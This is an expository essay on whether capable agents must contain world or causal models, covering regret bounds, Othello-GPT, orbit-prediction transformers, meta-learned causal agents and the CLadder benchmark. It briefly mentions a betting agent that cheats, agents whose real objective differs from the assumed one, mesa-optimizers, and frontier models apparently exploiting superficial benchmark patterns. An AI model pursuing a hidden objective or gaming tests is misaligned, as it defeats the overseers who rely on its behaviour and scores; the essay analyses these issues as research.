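The guarantee in the 2025 theorem still depends on the goal on which the agent does worst. Aran Nayebi's *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) replaces this with average regret, which is much easier to measure. It uses the same either-or goals and also allows the agent to randomise.

Suppose the better of two buttons succeeds 75% of the time and the worse one 25% of the time. The better one then has a margin of 0.25 over an even chance. An agent that presses the worse button with probability w succeeds with probability 0.75 − 0.5w, which falls short of the best possible by a fraction 0.5w/0.75 = w/1.5. If this shortfall averages 0.02, w can average at most 0.03. Low regret therefore limits how often the agent chooses wrongly when the choice is clear, but not when it is nearly even, because a mistake then barely lowers the chance of success. However,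 few values of k lead to nearly even choices, and their share shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

Nayebi's bound adds these two sources of error. Leaving out a small term that shrinks in proportion to 1/n, the average error in the recovered transition probabilities is at most

t/√n + δ̄/c, where c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ) and t = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)).

Here n is the number of tries, δ̄ is the average regret, and γ is the margin above which a choice counts as clear. With n = 400, γ = 0.25 and δ̄ = 0.02, c is 0.667 and t is 1.73, so the bound is

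1.73/20 + 0.02/0.667 ≈ 0.087 + 0.03 = 0.117.

The margin is used only in the proof, so one can choose whichever value gives the lowest bound. Here, even the best choice lowers the bound only to about 0.11.

This guarantee is weaker than it looks. The average covers every combination of state, action and next state, and in an environment with 20 states the transition probabilities average 1/20. Someone who guessed zero for all of them would have an average error of 0.05. With these figures, the bound is lower than the error from guessing zero only if there are eight states or fewer. A more precise version is tighter for probabilities near 0 or 1, but it still includes the 0.03. The guarantee is stronger for better agents. With 10,000 tries and an average regret of 0.005, the bound falls to about 0.025.

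Nayebi's other results concern agents that see only part of the state. The observer can no longer ask about transitions between states, because the agent doesn't know which state it is in. Instead, the agent bets on what it will see if it takes a given series of actions. A bet for or against an event reveals only whether its probability is above one half, and Nayebi constructs two environments in which the best bets are always the same although the probabilities differ. To recover the probabilities, the observer lets the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, and varies that chance. With ten different lotteries and an average regret of 0.01, the mean squared error of the recovered probabilities is at most 2 × 0.01 + 1/(4 × 10²) = 0.0225, or a typical error of 0.15.

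Like Yamin and colleagues, Nayebi finds that an agent's memory must distinguish situations that call for conflicting choices, and he also calculates a minimum regret for confusing them. Suppose two histories end with the same observation but call for opposite bets, each at a margin of at least 0.25. If the agent's memory is the same after both in 30% of the cases tested, its average regret must be at least 0.1.

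An agent with a limited range of tasks may need a model of only part of its environment. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) proved that agents that do what users ask for in words must have such a partial model, covering the states and actions relevant to those requests. In their tabletop robotics experiments, partial models gave higher rewards than full ones because the search for a plan had fewer options to consider.

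### Interventions but not counterfactuals

A transition probability, P(next state | state, action), is written like an observational prediction. It is also an interventional one if choosing an action amounts to setting it from outside. Nayebi explicitly assumes this and adds any mismatch between the observational and interventional probabilities to the error bound.

The assumption can fail if the description of the state leaves something out. For example, a delivery robot might take a steep short cut only when its battery is full, while its log doesn't record the battery level. Suppose the short cut works 90% of the time with a full battery and 30% of the time with a low one. The logged success rate will be 90%, but if the battery is full half the time, a robot that took the short cut regardless would succeed only 60% of the time. The battery level is a confounder, and including it in the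 state would remove the problem. An agent that picks its actions at random while it learns also avoids the problem, because the battery level then doesn't influence the choice.

Even a perfect table of interventional probabilities is generally not enough to answer counterfactual questions, for the same reason that a perfect randomised trial can't distinguish a useless treatment from one that saves half the patients and kills the other half. If a robot tries one door and it stays shut, the table doesn't show whether another door would have opened at that moment, unless chance plays no part in what happens next. Nayebi's theorem therefore reaches only the middle, interventional level of Pearl's hierarchy, as the 2024 theorem did.

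### Behavioural and structural claims

None of these proofs depends on how the agent makes its choices. They therefore support the behavioural claim that someone can reconstruct a model from what the agent does, but not the structural claim that the agent contains the model and uses it. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that people use the term "world model" for many different things, and that even a policy can be seen as implicitly containing one.

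Critics of the 2024 theorem compare it to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's proof in the 1940s that anyone whose choices between gambles obey a few axioms behaves as if they were maximising expected utility. An economist can compute a utility function from such choices, but the person need not have one in their head. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) describes a recent version of the good regulator theorem that is explicitly of this as-if kind. In that version, an outside observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment, and the "model" is the observer's interpretation.

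In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) object to behavioural tests for a similar reason. A program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe by looking up the sequence of moves in a list. They think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game.

Richens and colleagues reply that learning a good enough policy is "informationally equivalent" to learning a world model. Anyone who has the policy can compute the transition probabilities to within the error bound, so the policy must contain that information. The analogy with utility fails because their procedure recovers facts about the environment. One can attribute beliefs and utilities to an agent that has learned nothing and acts completely at random. But a robot's choices could reveal how often a sticky door opens only if that information had reached the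 robot. In a neural network, the policy is a function of the activations (the numbers computed between input and output), so the activations must contain the information too. Richens and colleagues accept that their theorem doesn't show that an agent uses the information for planning.

This seems right, but it leaves open what form the information takes. For an environment with 20 states and five actions, measuring every transition at a depth of 50 takes around 100,000 either-or goals, and a computer could easily store the answers in a list. With a million states, it would take around 250 trillion goals, and an agent that could handle them all would have to generate its answers from something much more compact. That might be a model in the ordinary sense, or a large collection of rules of thumb that together contain the same information. Nayebi's result about memory is a little closer to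 a claim about structure, since it requires the agent's internal state to differ after certain histories, but it doesn't require the memory to be organised in any particular way.

Like the 2024 theorem, the behavioural claim could help people oversee agents. Several proposals for safe AI need an accurate model of the environment to check an agent's plans. Richens and colleagues suggest extracting one from the agent itself, without access to its internals. The extracted model would also become more accurate as the agent became more capable, which is when overseers would need it most. As with the betting agent, though, the observer has to know the agent's real objective, because an agent with a different objective from the one assumed might press whichever button served that objective.

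The structural claim is more relevant to danger. An agent with a list of memorised answers has information about its environment, but it can't use the list to pursue an objective that the list doesn't cover. An agent that holds a model and can plan with it could use the same model to pursue any objective, as in the example of the betting agent that cheats. A model inside the agent would also give overseers something to find, monitor and perhaps edit. Evidence about what is inside trained networks therefore matters more for judging this danger than further theorems about behaviour.

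### Editing the board in Othello-GPT

The best-known evidence of this kind comes from a small network called Othello-GPT. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs change colour, so a single move can change much of the board.

Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict legal moves. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) describes the training data as 20 million game transcripts, each a list of moves such as "D3, E3". They did not give the network the rules or indicate that there was a board.

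The researchers then trained probes, small separate models that predict some feature from a network's activations. The probes could recover the state of the whole board. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this alone was weak evidence, because the probes were complex enough that they might have computed the board themselves. So the researchers edited the activations to represent a different board, such as one with a disc flipped. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the edited board but not on the real one. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) points out that some of the edited boards could never arise in an ordinary game, which makes it hard to explain the result by memorised positions.

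Later work removed much of the doubt about the probes. Neel Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that simple linear probes also work if they label each disc as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises several studies as showing that the network first updates its board and then uses it to predict legal moves.

Richens and colleagues warn that evidence from such edits risks being circular, because anyone who assumes that an agent will respond sensibly to a change in its internal model has nearly assumed that it has a causal model. The warning does not apply to the Othello-GPT work, where the researchers measured the response and could have found that it was not sensible.

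The edits support a limited structural claim, that the board inside the network affects its predictions. They do not show that the network could predict the results of interventions on the world. Li and colleagues deliberately define a world model as a representation of the current state and leave the effects of actions to future work, whereas Richens and colleagues' claim is about those effects. Othello-GPT also has no objective beyond predicting legal moves, so it provides little evidence about planning.

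In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) examined how well the network has learned the rules that turn one board into the next. Over 1,000 games, the probability it gave to illegal moves stayed low but rose as games went on, reaching 7.1% by move 58. Linear probes on the activations could be used to identify whether a move was legal and, if not, which rule it broke, such as moving onto an occupied square or trapping no discs. Cao and colleagues haven't yet edited the activations to test whether the network uses this information.

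The choice of training games makes a large difference. Cao and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested a version trained on championship games. That version would accept a move after one opening and reject it after another, even though both openings led to the same board. Replacing a small fraction of its moves with other legal moves made most of its games invalid. The version trained on random legal moves didn't have these problems. Championship players avoid most legal moves, so a network trained on their games can predict well without learning what those moves would do. This fits the theorems, in which a system that handles a narrower range of situations needs a less complete model.

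### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

A system may also have a good representation for its original task and fail to use it for anything else. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting stars. It predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly, with an R² (a measure of how well predictions fit the data) above 0.9999 out of a maximum of 1. They then trained it further to predict the force of gravity on the planets, which by Newton's law, F ∝ m₁m₂/r², depends only on the two masses and the distance between them. A network that used Newtonian mechanics to predict the orbits should have learned the new task easily.

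The network did badly. Vafa and colleagues searched for the formula that best described its force predictions in five samples of solar systems and got a different formula each time. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. The same search found Newton's law all five times when applied to the predictions of a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities. The network had apparently learned separate rules of thumb for different cases.

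They ran a related test on Othello. They trained networks on 100 examples at a time, with arbitrary labels that depended only on the board, and checked whether the networks then gave the same label to different sequences of moves that led to the same board. On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, a transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.70, and an untrained one scored 0.71. The trained networks tended to treat different boards alike if they had the same legal moves. These networks seem to have learned enough of the board to work out legal moves and not much more.

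That conclusion may be a little too strong. In another of the paper's tests, the networks learned from many more examples to identify which colour had more discs on the board. The transformer trained on Othello got 96% right and the untrained one 75%, so it had clearly learned something about the board from predicting moves that was useful for another task. Still, these tests bear more directly on danger than the editing experiments do, because the worry about causal models is that an agent could reuse what it has learned for a new objective. Othello-GPT shows that a network can use a representation of the board for one task without readily using it for others.

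Vafa and colleagues also gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a list of a planet's positions with ten of the force values filled in, and asked for the rest. Most of the answers were poor. But the test was small, the prompt didn't say that the values were forces, and all three models are from the first half of 2025, so the results are weak evidence about current systems.

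Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure with orbits to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own arbitrary symbol, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. It never fully did, and without accurate distances it couldn't have computed gravity. Liu and colleagues used plain numbers instead, and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. They then varied how many past positions the network was given, and measured how well linear probes could read various quantities from its activations.

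| R² of the best linear probe | Network sees 2 positions | Network sees 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force of gravity | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Shape of the orbit | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

With 100 positions, the network seems to fit an ellipse to the past orbit and continue it, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did before Newton. With only two positions it can't do that, and it computes something very close to the force. Some of this is almost automatic, because over a short time step the force is nearly proportional to the next position minus twice the current one plus the previous one. Any network that represents all three accurately therefore also represents the force. Liu and colleagues relied on probes and didn't edit the activations, so their evidence that the network uses the force is weaker than the evidence that Othello-GPT uses its representation of the board.

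The network that fitted ellipses also made better long-range predictions, because it was less sensitive to noise. Training for accuracy alone would therefore favour the ellipse over the law of gravity. The two networks would differ under an intervention, such as a rocket pushing the planet onto a new orbit. A network that used the last two positions could predict correctly as soon as it had seen two positions after the push. A network that fitted one ellipse to the last 100 positions would mix the old orbit with the new one for much longer. Their training did not require them to cope with such a push. Liu and colleagues speculate that only a system that has learned the mechanism can generalise far beyond its training data, which is what the theorems would suggest.

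## Reinforcement learning agents that learn to experiment

The networks that predicted orbits and Othello moves were trained only on observations, and nothing in their training required them to learn what causes what. An agent trained by reinforcement learning can run experiments, which help it earn more reward if its tasks differ in their causal structure. Since 2019, researchers have tested whether ordinary training leads such agents to learn about causes without being designed to do so.

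### A learning procedure inside a network

The first tests used meta-reinforcement learning, in which one learning process trains a network to carry out another. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network, which takes its input one step at a time and carries a set of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. They gave it a long series of randomly generated tasks, with several attempts at each. At every step the network received its latest observation, action and reward, and a signal showing whether the attempt had ended. The hidden state carried over between attempts and reset only when a new task began.

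An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm slowly adjusted the network's weights (the strengths of its connections) to raise the total reward over all attempts at a task. An action that brings no reward on the first attempt can therefore still increase the total if it reveals something useful for later attempts.

One family of tasks used slot machines. Each machine paid 1 or nothing, with a probability that changed from task to task. No machine was better than the others on average across tasks, so always choosing the same one did no better than choosing at random. To do better, the network had to try several machines, keep track of the results in its hidden state, and settle on a good one. Duan and colleagues compared its winnings with those of the Gittins index, a method that is optimal for a closely related problem.

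| Task | Random choice | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 machines, 10 pulls | 5.0 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 machines, 100 pulls | 49.9 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 machines, 500 pulls | 249.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

The network fell short on the largest task. When the researchers trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins method, it did as well as the method itself. The shortfall therefore came from the trial-and-error training, not from a limit on what the network could compute.

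This matters for safety because the learned procedure keeps learning after training ends. The system's behaviour can still change when its weights are fixed, because its hidden state keeps changing. Someone who watches the slot-machine network's first few pulls can't tell which machine it will favour by the hundredth. If the learned procedure can also discover causes, an agent could learn after deployment how to influence something it never encountered in training.

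*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) introduced the term "mesa-optimizer" for a trained network that itself searches through possible plans according to some objective, not necessarily the one its developers intended. It is debatable whether an RL² agent qualifies. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning* objects that a policy that depends on past observations is "extremely basic RL theory", and that people call it a learning algorithm only because researchers have studied slot-machine problems under that name. The objection to the label is fair, since an agent can keep a tally of payouts without searching through plans, but a tally is enough to change the agent's behaviour after training.

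### Five nodes and a quiz

In *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019), Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues used this method on tasks that each had a different causal graph. Every graph had five nodes and ten possible arrows. Each possible arrow had a weight of −1, 0 or 1, with 0 meaning no arrow, so there were 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible graphs. A node's value was the weighted sum of its parents' values plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. One node without parents was always hidden, so it could act as an unseen confounder.

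An episode had five steps. In each of the first four, the information phase, the agent chose a visible node and saw the values of all the visible nodes. In the fifth, the quiz, the environment set one visible node to −5 and told the agent which. The agent then picked a node and received its value as reward. Random picks earn −1.25 on average, because a quarter of them land on the node at −5. An agent that only avoids that node earns about 0. To earn more, it has to predict which node the change will raise. Dasgupta and colleagues fixed the weights and tested the agents on 408 graphs held out of training, along with every relabelled version of them.

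Correlations can mislead in the quiz. For example, suppose a hidden node H affects A and C with weight 1 and B with weight −1, and A affects C with weight −1. If A happens to be −5 in the undisturbed system, H is −2.5 on average, because the low value is equally likely to come from H or from A's own noise. But if the environment forces A to −5, H stays near 0.

| | Average value of B | Average value of C |
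|---|---|---|
| A happens to be −5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| The environment sets A to −5 | 0 | 5 |

An agent that knew only the top row would have no reason to prefer C. It would earn 2.5 on average by tossing a coin, while an agent that knew the bottom row would earn 5.

The researchers trained separate agents under three conditions:

- **Observational.** The most successful version of this agent chose a node and saw a sample from the undisturbed system in which that node happened to equal 5.
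- **Interventional.** The agent's choice forced the node to 5.
- **Counterfactual.** The agent intervened in the same way, but the quiz asked what would have happened in the last information step under a different intervention. The noise from that step therefore applied to the quiz too.

The observational agent earned more reward than a baseline that chose optimally using the exact correlations alone (p = 6 × 10⁻⁵), but only when the quiz node had parents. When it has no parents, observing its value and setting it lead to the same predictions, so causal knowledge brings no advantage.

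The interventional agent did only slightly better than the observational one overall (p = 0.06), but it did clearly better (p = 10⁻⁵) when the quiz node shared a hidden cause with another node, as A does in the example. These are the cases where observations generally can't reveal the effect of an intervention. An agent that treated setting a variable the same as seeing its value wouldn't be expected to improve in just those cases, so this is the best evidence that the agent used its interventions and didn't rely on correlations.

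The counterfactual agent beat the interventional one only when several nodes tied for the highest average value and noise determined which was best. The gain was small, since picking the better of two tied nodes is worth only about 0.06 points, but it appeared where counterfactual reasoning should help.

### How much causal reasoning the quiz required

An agent could do well in these tests without working out the graph. In all 59,049 graphs, arrows ran only from lower-numbered to higher-numbered nodes, so training could teach the network that no node affects an earlier one. Every node also had the same amount of noise, which provides further information about what causes what. The observational agent's success is compatible with the causal hierarchy theorem because, besides its observations, the agent had assumptions learned from thousands of similar graphs.

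The interventional quiz allowed a different shortcut. Because the effects were linear, setting a node to −5 did the opposite of setting it to 5. An agent that had already set every visible node to 5 could recall what happened when it set the quiz node, and pick the node that had fallen furthest. This is an interventional prediction, but it requires only remembering a dozen numbers and changing their sign. Dasgupta and colleagues also tried graphs with quadratic effects, where a direct effect is proportional to X + X². That expression equals 30 for X = 5 and 20 for X = −5, so remembered results would still have been a good guide to direct effects.

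They also found that agents that chose their own experiments did better than agents that experimented at random. But with four steps and four visible nodes, an agent can do well by setting each node once, in any order. Random choices miss the quiz node 32% of the time, so an agent could beat them with this fixed routine, without using earlier results to choose its next experiment.

Sauter and Acar (2024) later set a harder task in *CORE*, training an agent to reconstruct the causal graph itself while choosing interventions. The agent successfully reconstructed unseen graphs with up to ten variables.

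### Learning from recordings of experiments

Dasgupta and colleagues' interventional agents learned by intervening millions of times, whereas a language model mostly learns by predicting text that people wrote. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked whether a system could learn to experiment from such passive data, as a student might from a textbook about past experiments.

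Researchers recorded an expert program working on random graphs with five variables, A to E. The expert first set each variable once to see what it affected. It then received a goal, such as making E as high as possible, and chose the best intervention. The researchers trained a transformer to predict the expert's next action from the recording so far. The transformer acted only after training, when it had to run its own experiments on new graphs and use the results.

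D never affected E in the training graphs, even indirectly, but in the test graphs the strongest influence on E ran through D. The agent still earned close to the maximum reward, whereas a system that had only memorised which variables tend to matter would have failed.

The setup also removed the shortcuts in the earlier quiz. The order of the variables changed from graph to graph, so an arrow's direction was no longer predictable in general. Effects were also asymmetrical, because each variable's value passed through a function that shrank negative numbers to a fifth of their size. Suppose that setting A to 4 lowers E to −1.6, while setting B to 4 raises E to 4. An agent that repeated its best result, or one that looked for the largest change, would set B to 4. Setting A to −4 would be better, raising E to 8, because the drop to −1.6 was a drop to −8 before shrinking. Lampinen and colleagues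 compared the agent's choices with these two rules and with two others based on correlations. The agent's choices matched the optimal ones significantly more closely than they matched any of the rules.

The agents did much worse when the researchers replaced their experiments with passive observation of the new graph, in both training and testing. They also did worse when their training was less varied, which fits the theorems about robustness. The main agent's training data covered 1,277 graph structures. Agents trained on 428 coped less well with the new graphs, and those trained on 195 did poorly.

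In a version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered in each episode, and the expert experimented only on those. The agent learned to do the same for combinations of variables that never appeared in the recordings.

Lampinen and colleagues then tested Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, trained only to predict text. In a simple written game, Chinchilla could change an object's colour, shape or texture, and had to find out which kind of difference earned a reward. Its prompt contained four worked examples in which only two of the three mattered. Chinchilla could still solve games in which the third mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. The researchers chose the best of ten prompts for each test, and the examples always tried colour, shape and texture in the same order. Chinchilla could therefore copy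 the sequence of experiments, but had to draw the right conclusion itself.

These results weaken the view that text alone cannot teach a system about intervention. Pearl argued in 2018 that such learning stays at the level of association, but Lampinen and colleagues point out that passive data can include the results of interventions. Scientific papers report such results, which are still evidence about causes when a system learns them by reading. The agent's success is also consistent with the causal hierarchy, because the agent learned a method from the recordings and then learned about each new graph through its own interventions.

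However, the expert's recordings were unusually helpful because they showed every variable and every action, and the expert used no other information. In practice, a doctor may order a test because a patient looks pale but not write that down. A system that imitates the doctor from the notes alone can learn the wrong reason for the test. Lampinen and colleagues cite theoretical work by Pedro Ortega and colleagues showing that imitation can fail when the expert has such hidden information. They also expect that agents that learn by acting will usually develop more robust strategies.

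### Newer agents and the choice of the next experiment

Researchers have since applied meta-reinforcement learning to language models. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave a 4-billion-parameter model three attempts at each task and counted rewards from later attempts towards earlier actions as well. After a failed attempt, the model wrote notes for its next one. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same number of attempts, the method raised success rates by 11 percentage points on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, 14 on Minesweeper and 19 on a simulated shopping site. The model's weights stayed fixed during these tests, and it adapted by reading its own history.

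Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *Agentic In-Context Learning*, studied how agents choose what to investigate next based on the results so far, a step the earlier studies had made easy. Their transformers had to guess a hidden answer using tools that gave unreliable clues and carried a penalty for each use. The tools' reliability and penalties changed in every episode, so no fixed routine would work. The tasks didn't involve causal graphs, but they were simple enough for the researchers to calculate the best possible strategy.

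Transformers rewarded only for the final answer came closest to the optimal strategy, which plans several steps ahead, while those rewarded for the immediate progress from each clue came closest to a strategy that looks one step ahead. Both kinds of transformer made similar errors in tracking the evidence. This suggests that two agents can have equally good information about their situation while only one uses it to plan far ahead, which bears on whether a world model is what makes an agent dangerous. The two rewards also produced this difference in a small pretrained language model, although it was still told how reliable each tool was. Without such help, designing experiments seems to be the main difficulty. *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu and Peng, 2026) traced 94.5% of the mistakes of agents built on 13 language models to their choice of experiments.

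You can't tell from a network's high scores which procedure it has learned. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, tested transformers that chose between slot machines about as well as Thompson sampling, a standard method that draws a guess from its current beliefs and acts on it. An agent with consistent beliefs would treat three wins and then a loss on one machine as the same evidence as a loss and then three wins. The transformers' choices changed systematically when the researchers rearranged the evidence in ways that should have made no difference, so they had learned a procedure other than Thompson sampling.

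### When observations and experiments conflict

A deployed agent usually has old records as well as the results of its own experiments, and these can support opposite conclusions. *Evidence-Type Competition* (Xun, July 2026) tested what small language models do when this happens. The models were transformers with about 26 million parameters, trained from scratch on numerical records from artificial causal systems. In the 50 test systems, a hidden confounder made X and Y negatively correlated, even though raising X raised Y. In one, the correlation was −0.86, but each unit added to X raised Y by about 0.5.

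The prompt contained a few records, followed by a question about the value of Y if somebody set X to a given number. Some records were observations, and others were experiments that showed what happened after somebody set X. Xun asked about five values of X and checked whether the predictions for Y rose, stayed roughly flat or fell. Each model in the table was trained and tested on the same kind of prompt, and its training questions were all about interventions.

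| Records in the prompt | Correct (rising) | Flat | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations only | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Observations and experiments | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Experiments only | 41 | 5 | 4 |
| Experiments only, harder training | 40 | 6 | 4 |

The four reversals in each of the last two rows are no more than chance would produce, since even a perfect reader of such noisy records would get the direction wrong about 9% of the time. The first row isn't surprising either, given the hidden confounder. Raising the share of interventional questions in training from zero to 100% didn't help these models get the direction right. The second row is more worrying, because the models often followed the correlation even though those prompts contained experiments that pointed the right way.

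According to Xun, the models learned a shortcut. Most pairs of variables in training had no confounder, so copying the correlation usually gave the right answer. On this account, the model can also learn from experiments, but observations in the prompt suppress that ability. Doubling the number of experiments in prompts that also contained observations didn't help, but without the observations the model got the direction right in 7 of 9 systems. In another test on 37 systems, it was right in 31 with one observation in the prompt, 22 with two and 17 with four.

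Removing the observations from a mixed prompt may have revealed a habit of answering "up" as well as an ability to read experiments. Raising X raised Y in every test system, and causal effects were positive throughout training too, so a model that always predicted a rise would have scored 50 out of 50. Xun discovered the problem by testing the models on systems from CLadder, a benchmark of causal questions, where some effects are negative. The models predicted a positive effect in 96% of those cases.

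Xun then retrained the models with positive and negative effects equally likely. The model that saw only experiments recovered 74% of the true effect on average, so it had learned to use them. The one that saw mixed prompts recovered nothing (−6%), which suggests that observations can stop a model from learning to use experiments. This undercuts Xun's summary that the ability is in the weights and the prompt only switches it off.

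Larger models didn't solve the problem. With 0.93 billion parameters and the original training data, the model with mixed prompts reversed the direction in 14 of the 44 systems for which it gave usable answers, compared with 3 of 50 for the model that saw only experiments. But the experiments-only model was right in only 14 of 50, because most of its predictions were flat. Even these models are tiny by current standards, and they learned from columns of numbers instead of ordinary text, so the results are weak evidence of how often a leading language model would make the same mistake. The retraining also didn't help on CLadder's systems, where the smaller models favoured positive answers about as strongly as before.

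## Written causal questions: what the CLadder benchmark measures

Xun's models take columns of numbers as input, but most tests of causal reasoning in language models use written questions. The best known is CLadder, which Zhijing Jin and colleagues released in 2023. Early models scored little better than chance on it. Current reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, get over 90% right. Researchers disagree about whether these models can reason about causes or have only learned the patterns of the program that generates the questions.

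### Causal parrots

A similar dispute began in 2023. Emre Kıcıman and colleagues reported that language models did well on tests of causal discovery (working out what causes what), counterfactuals and the causes of particular events. Matej Zečević and colleagues argued that such models may be "causal parrots", which repeat causal statements people have written. Chang and Geng (2026) report in *Epistemic Regret Minimization* that Zečević's group also gave formal arguments that a system trained to predict the next word can't learn to handle interventions.

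Both sides could be right about the test results. If someone asks whether altitude affects temperature or the reverse, a model can answer correctly because it has read the answer. That answer is real causal information and could help the model act, but it won't help with a system nobody has written about. The formal argument is weaker because text also contains the results of experiments, as Lampinen and colleagues pointed out.

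A test that separates reasoning from memory must use unfamiliar systems and supply the facts that a model would otherwise need to recall. CLadder was an attempt to build such a test.

### One question worked through

CLadder is a program as well as a set of questions. As *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) describes, the program takes a causal graph of yes-or-no variables, computes the answer to a question about it, and uses a template to put the question into words. Here is a made-up question in the same format:

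> Imagine a self-contained world with only these conditions. Age affects whether patients take a drug and whether they recover. The drug affects recovery. Of old patients, 30% recover without the drug and 40% with it. Of young patients, 80% recover without the drug and 90% with it. Half of all patients are old. Of old patients, 80% take the drug, and of young patients, 20% do. Does taking the drug increase the chance of recovery?

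The graph has arrows from age to the drug, from age to recovery, and from the drug to recovery, so age is a confounder. The formal method is to find the recovery rate in each age group and average over the ages:

P(recovery | do(drug)) = 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.65

P(recovery | do(no drug)) = 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.55.

The drug raises the chance of recovery by 10 percentage points, so the answer is yes. Simply comparing patients who took the drug with those who didn't would give the wrong answer. Only 50% of those who took it recover, compared with 70% of those who didn't, because most of the people who take the drug are old.

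That question is about an intervention. *CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reprints one of CLadder's counterfactual questions. In it, blowing out a candle that has wax makes a room dark, and the candle has wax. The task is to decide whether the room would be dark if nobody had blown the candle out. Another version replaces blowing out the candle with having a brother, so common sense doesn't help.

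Jin and colleagues also replaced the nouns with nonsense words, and the scores hardly changed, so the models can't have relied only on remembered causal facts. The answer key seems mostly sound. Xun recomputed the causal effects from CLadder's probability tables, and the results matched it for nine of the ten graph families.

### High scores and shortcuts

GPT-4 scored 64% in 2023. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) used the program to generate 9,866 new questions and tested several generations of models on them.

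| Model | Answering directly | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 55.5% | – |
| GPT-4 | 71.0% | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.3% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.4% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4% | 93.5% |

They also tested how well a system could do without causal reasoning. They trained a random forest, a simple statistical classifier, on surface features such as a question's length, its first two probabilities, and whether it contains the word "increase". The classifier answered 87% of the questions correctly.

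Comparing the first two probabilities is almost enough to answer many questions about the effect of a treatment. In the drug example, these are 30% without the drug and 40% with it, and comparing them gives the right answer even if age is ignored. In another group of questions, about two things that both affect a third, the answer to "does X affect Y?" is always no and the answer to "does X not affect Y?" is always yes. The forest answered all of the questions in this group correctly.

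Language models can learn such patterns too. Four small models scored between 52% and 64% before fine-tuning, above 80% after fine-tuning on 2,000 questions with their answers, and above 94% after 16,000. People have copied CLadder's questions to many public sites since 2023, so Clarke and colleagues think the leading models probably learned the patterns in training.

Clarke and colleagues looked for signs of this by removing parts of the questions. Removing the background and the causal graph lowered five frontier models' scores by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Removing one or all of the probabilities made the answer impossible to calculate, but the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. The researchers conclude that the models are most likely exploiting superficial patterns.

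### Good guesses without the graph

These results have other explanations. In the drug example, a reader could find the right method without seeing the graph, by knowing that a drug can't change anyone's age and noticing that the recovery rates are split by age.

The graph would matter more if the question were about high blood pressure instead of old age. Suppose the drug affects blood pressure and not the reverse, while all the figures stay the same. Then 50% of patients would recover if everyone took the drug and 70% if nobody did, so the answer would be no. Pairs of questions like this, with the same numbers but different graphs, could test whether models use the graph. Removing the graph from a question with an obvious default doesn't test whether they use it.

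A model can also guess well when a question leaves out a probability. Suppose a question gives a 30% chance of recovery without a drug but doesn't give the chance with it. If all values are equally likely, the missing figure is above 30% in 70% of cases, so the better guess is that the drug helps. Choosing the more likely answer in this way is right 75% of the time, averaged over all possible values of the known figure, compared with 50% for chance. A model could therefore beat chance on such questions without having seen CLadder.

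This doesn't explain the scores when all the numbers are missing. The models may have guessed from the story, since most people would expect a drug to help. They may also have scored higher because some questions didn't depend on the numbers, or because they had learned patterns from CLadder. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

The gain from reasoning is harder to explain by learned patterns. GPT-5.5 has the same training whether or not it reasons before answering, but reasoning raised its score from 81% to 95%. On counterfactuals without probabilities, like the one about the candle, the random forest scored 49%, no better than chance, while GPT-5.5 scored 70% when it answered directly and 94% with reasoning. These questions may contain subtler patterns, but the ones the forest used can't account for GPT-5.5's score.

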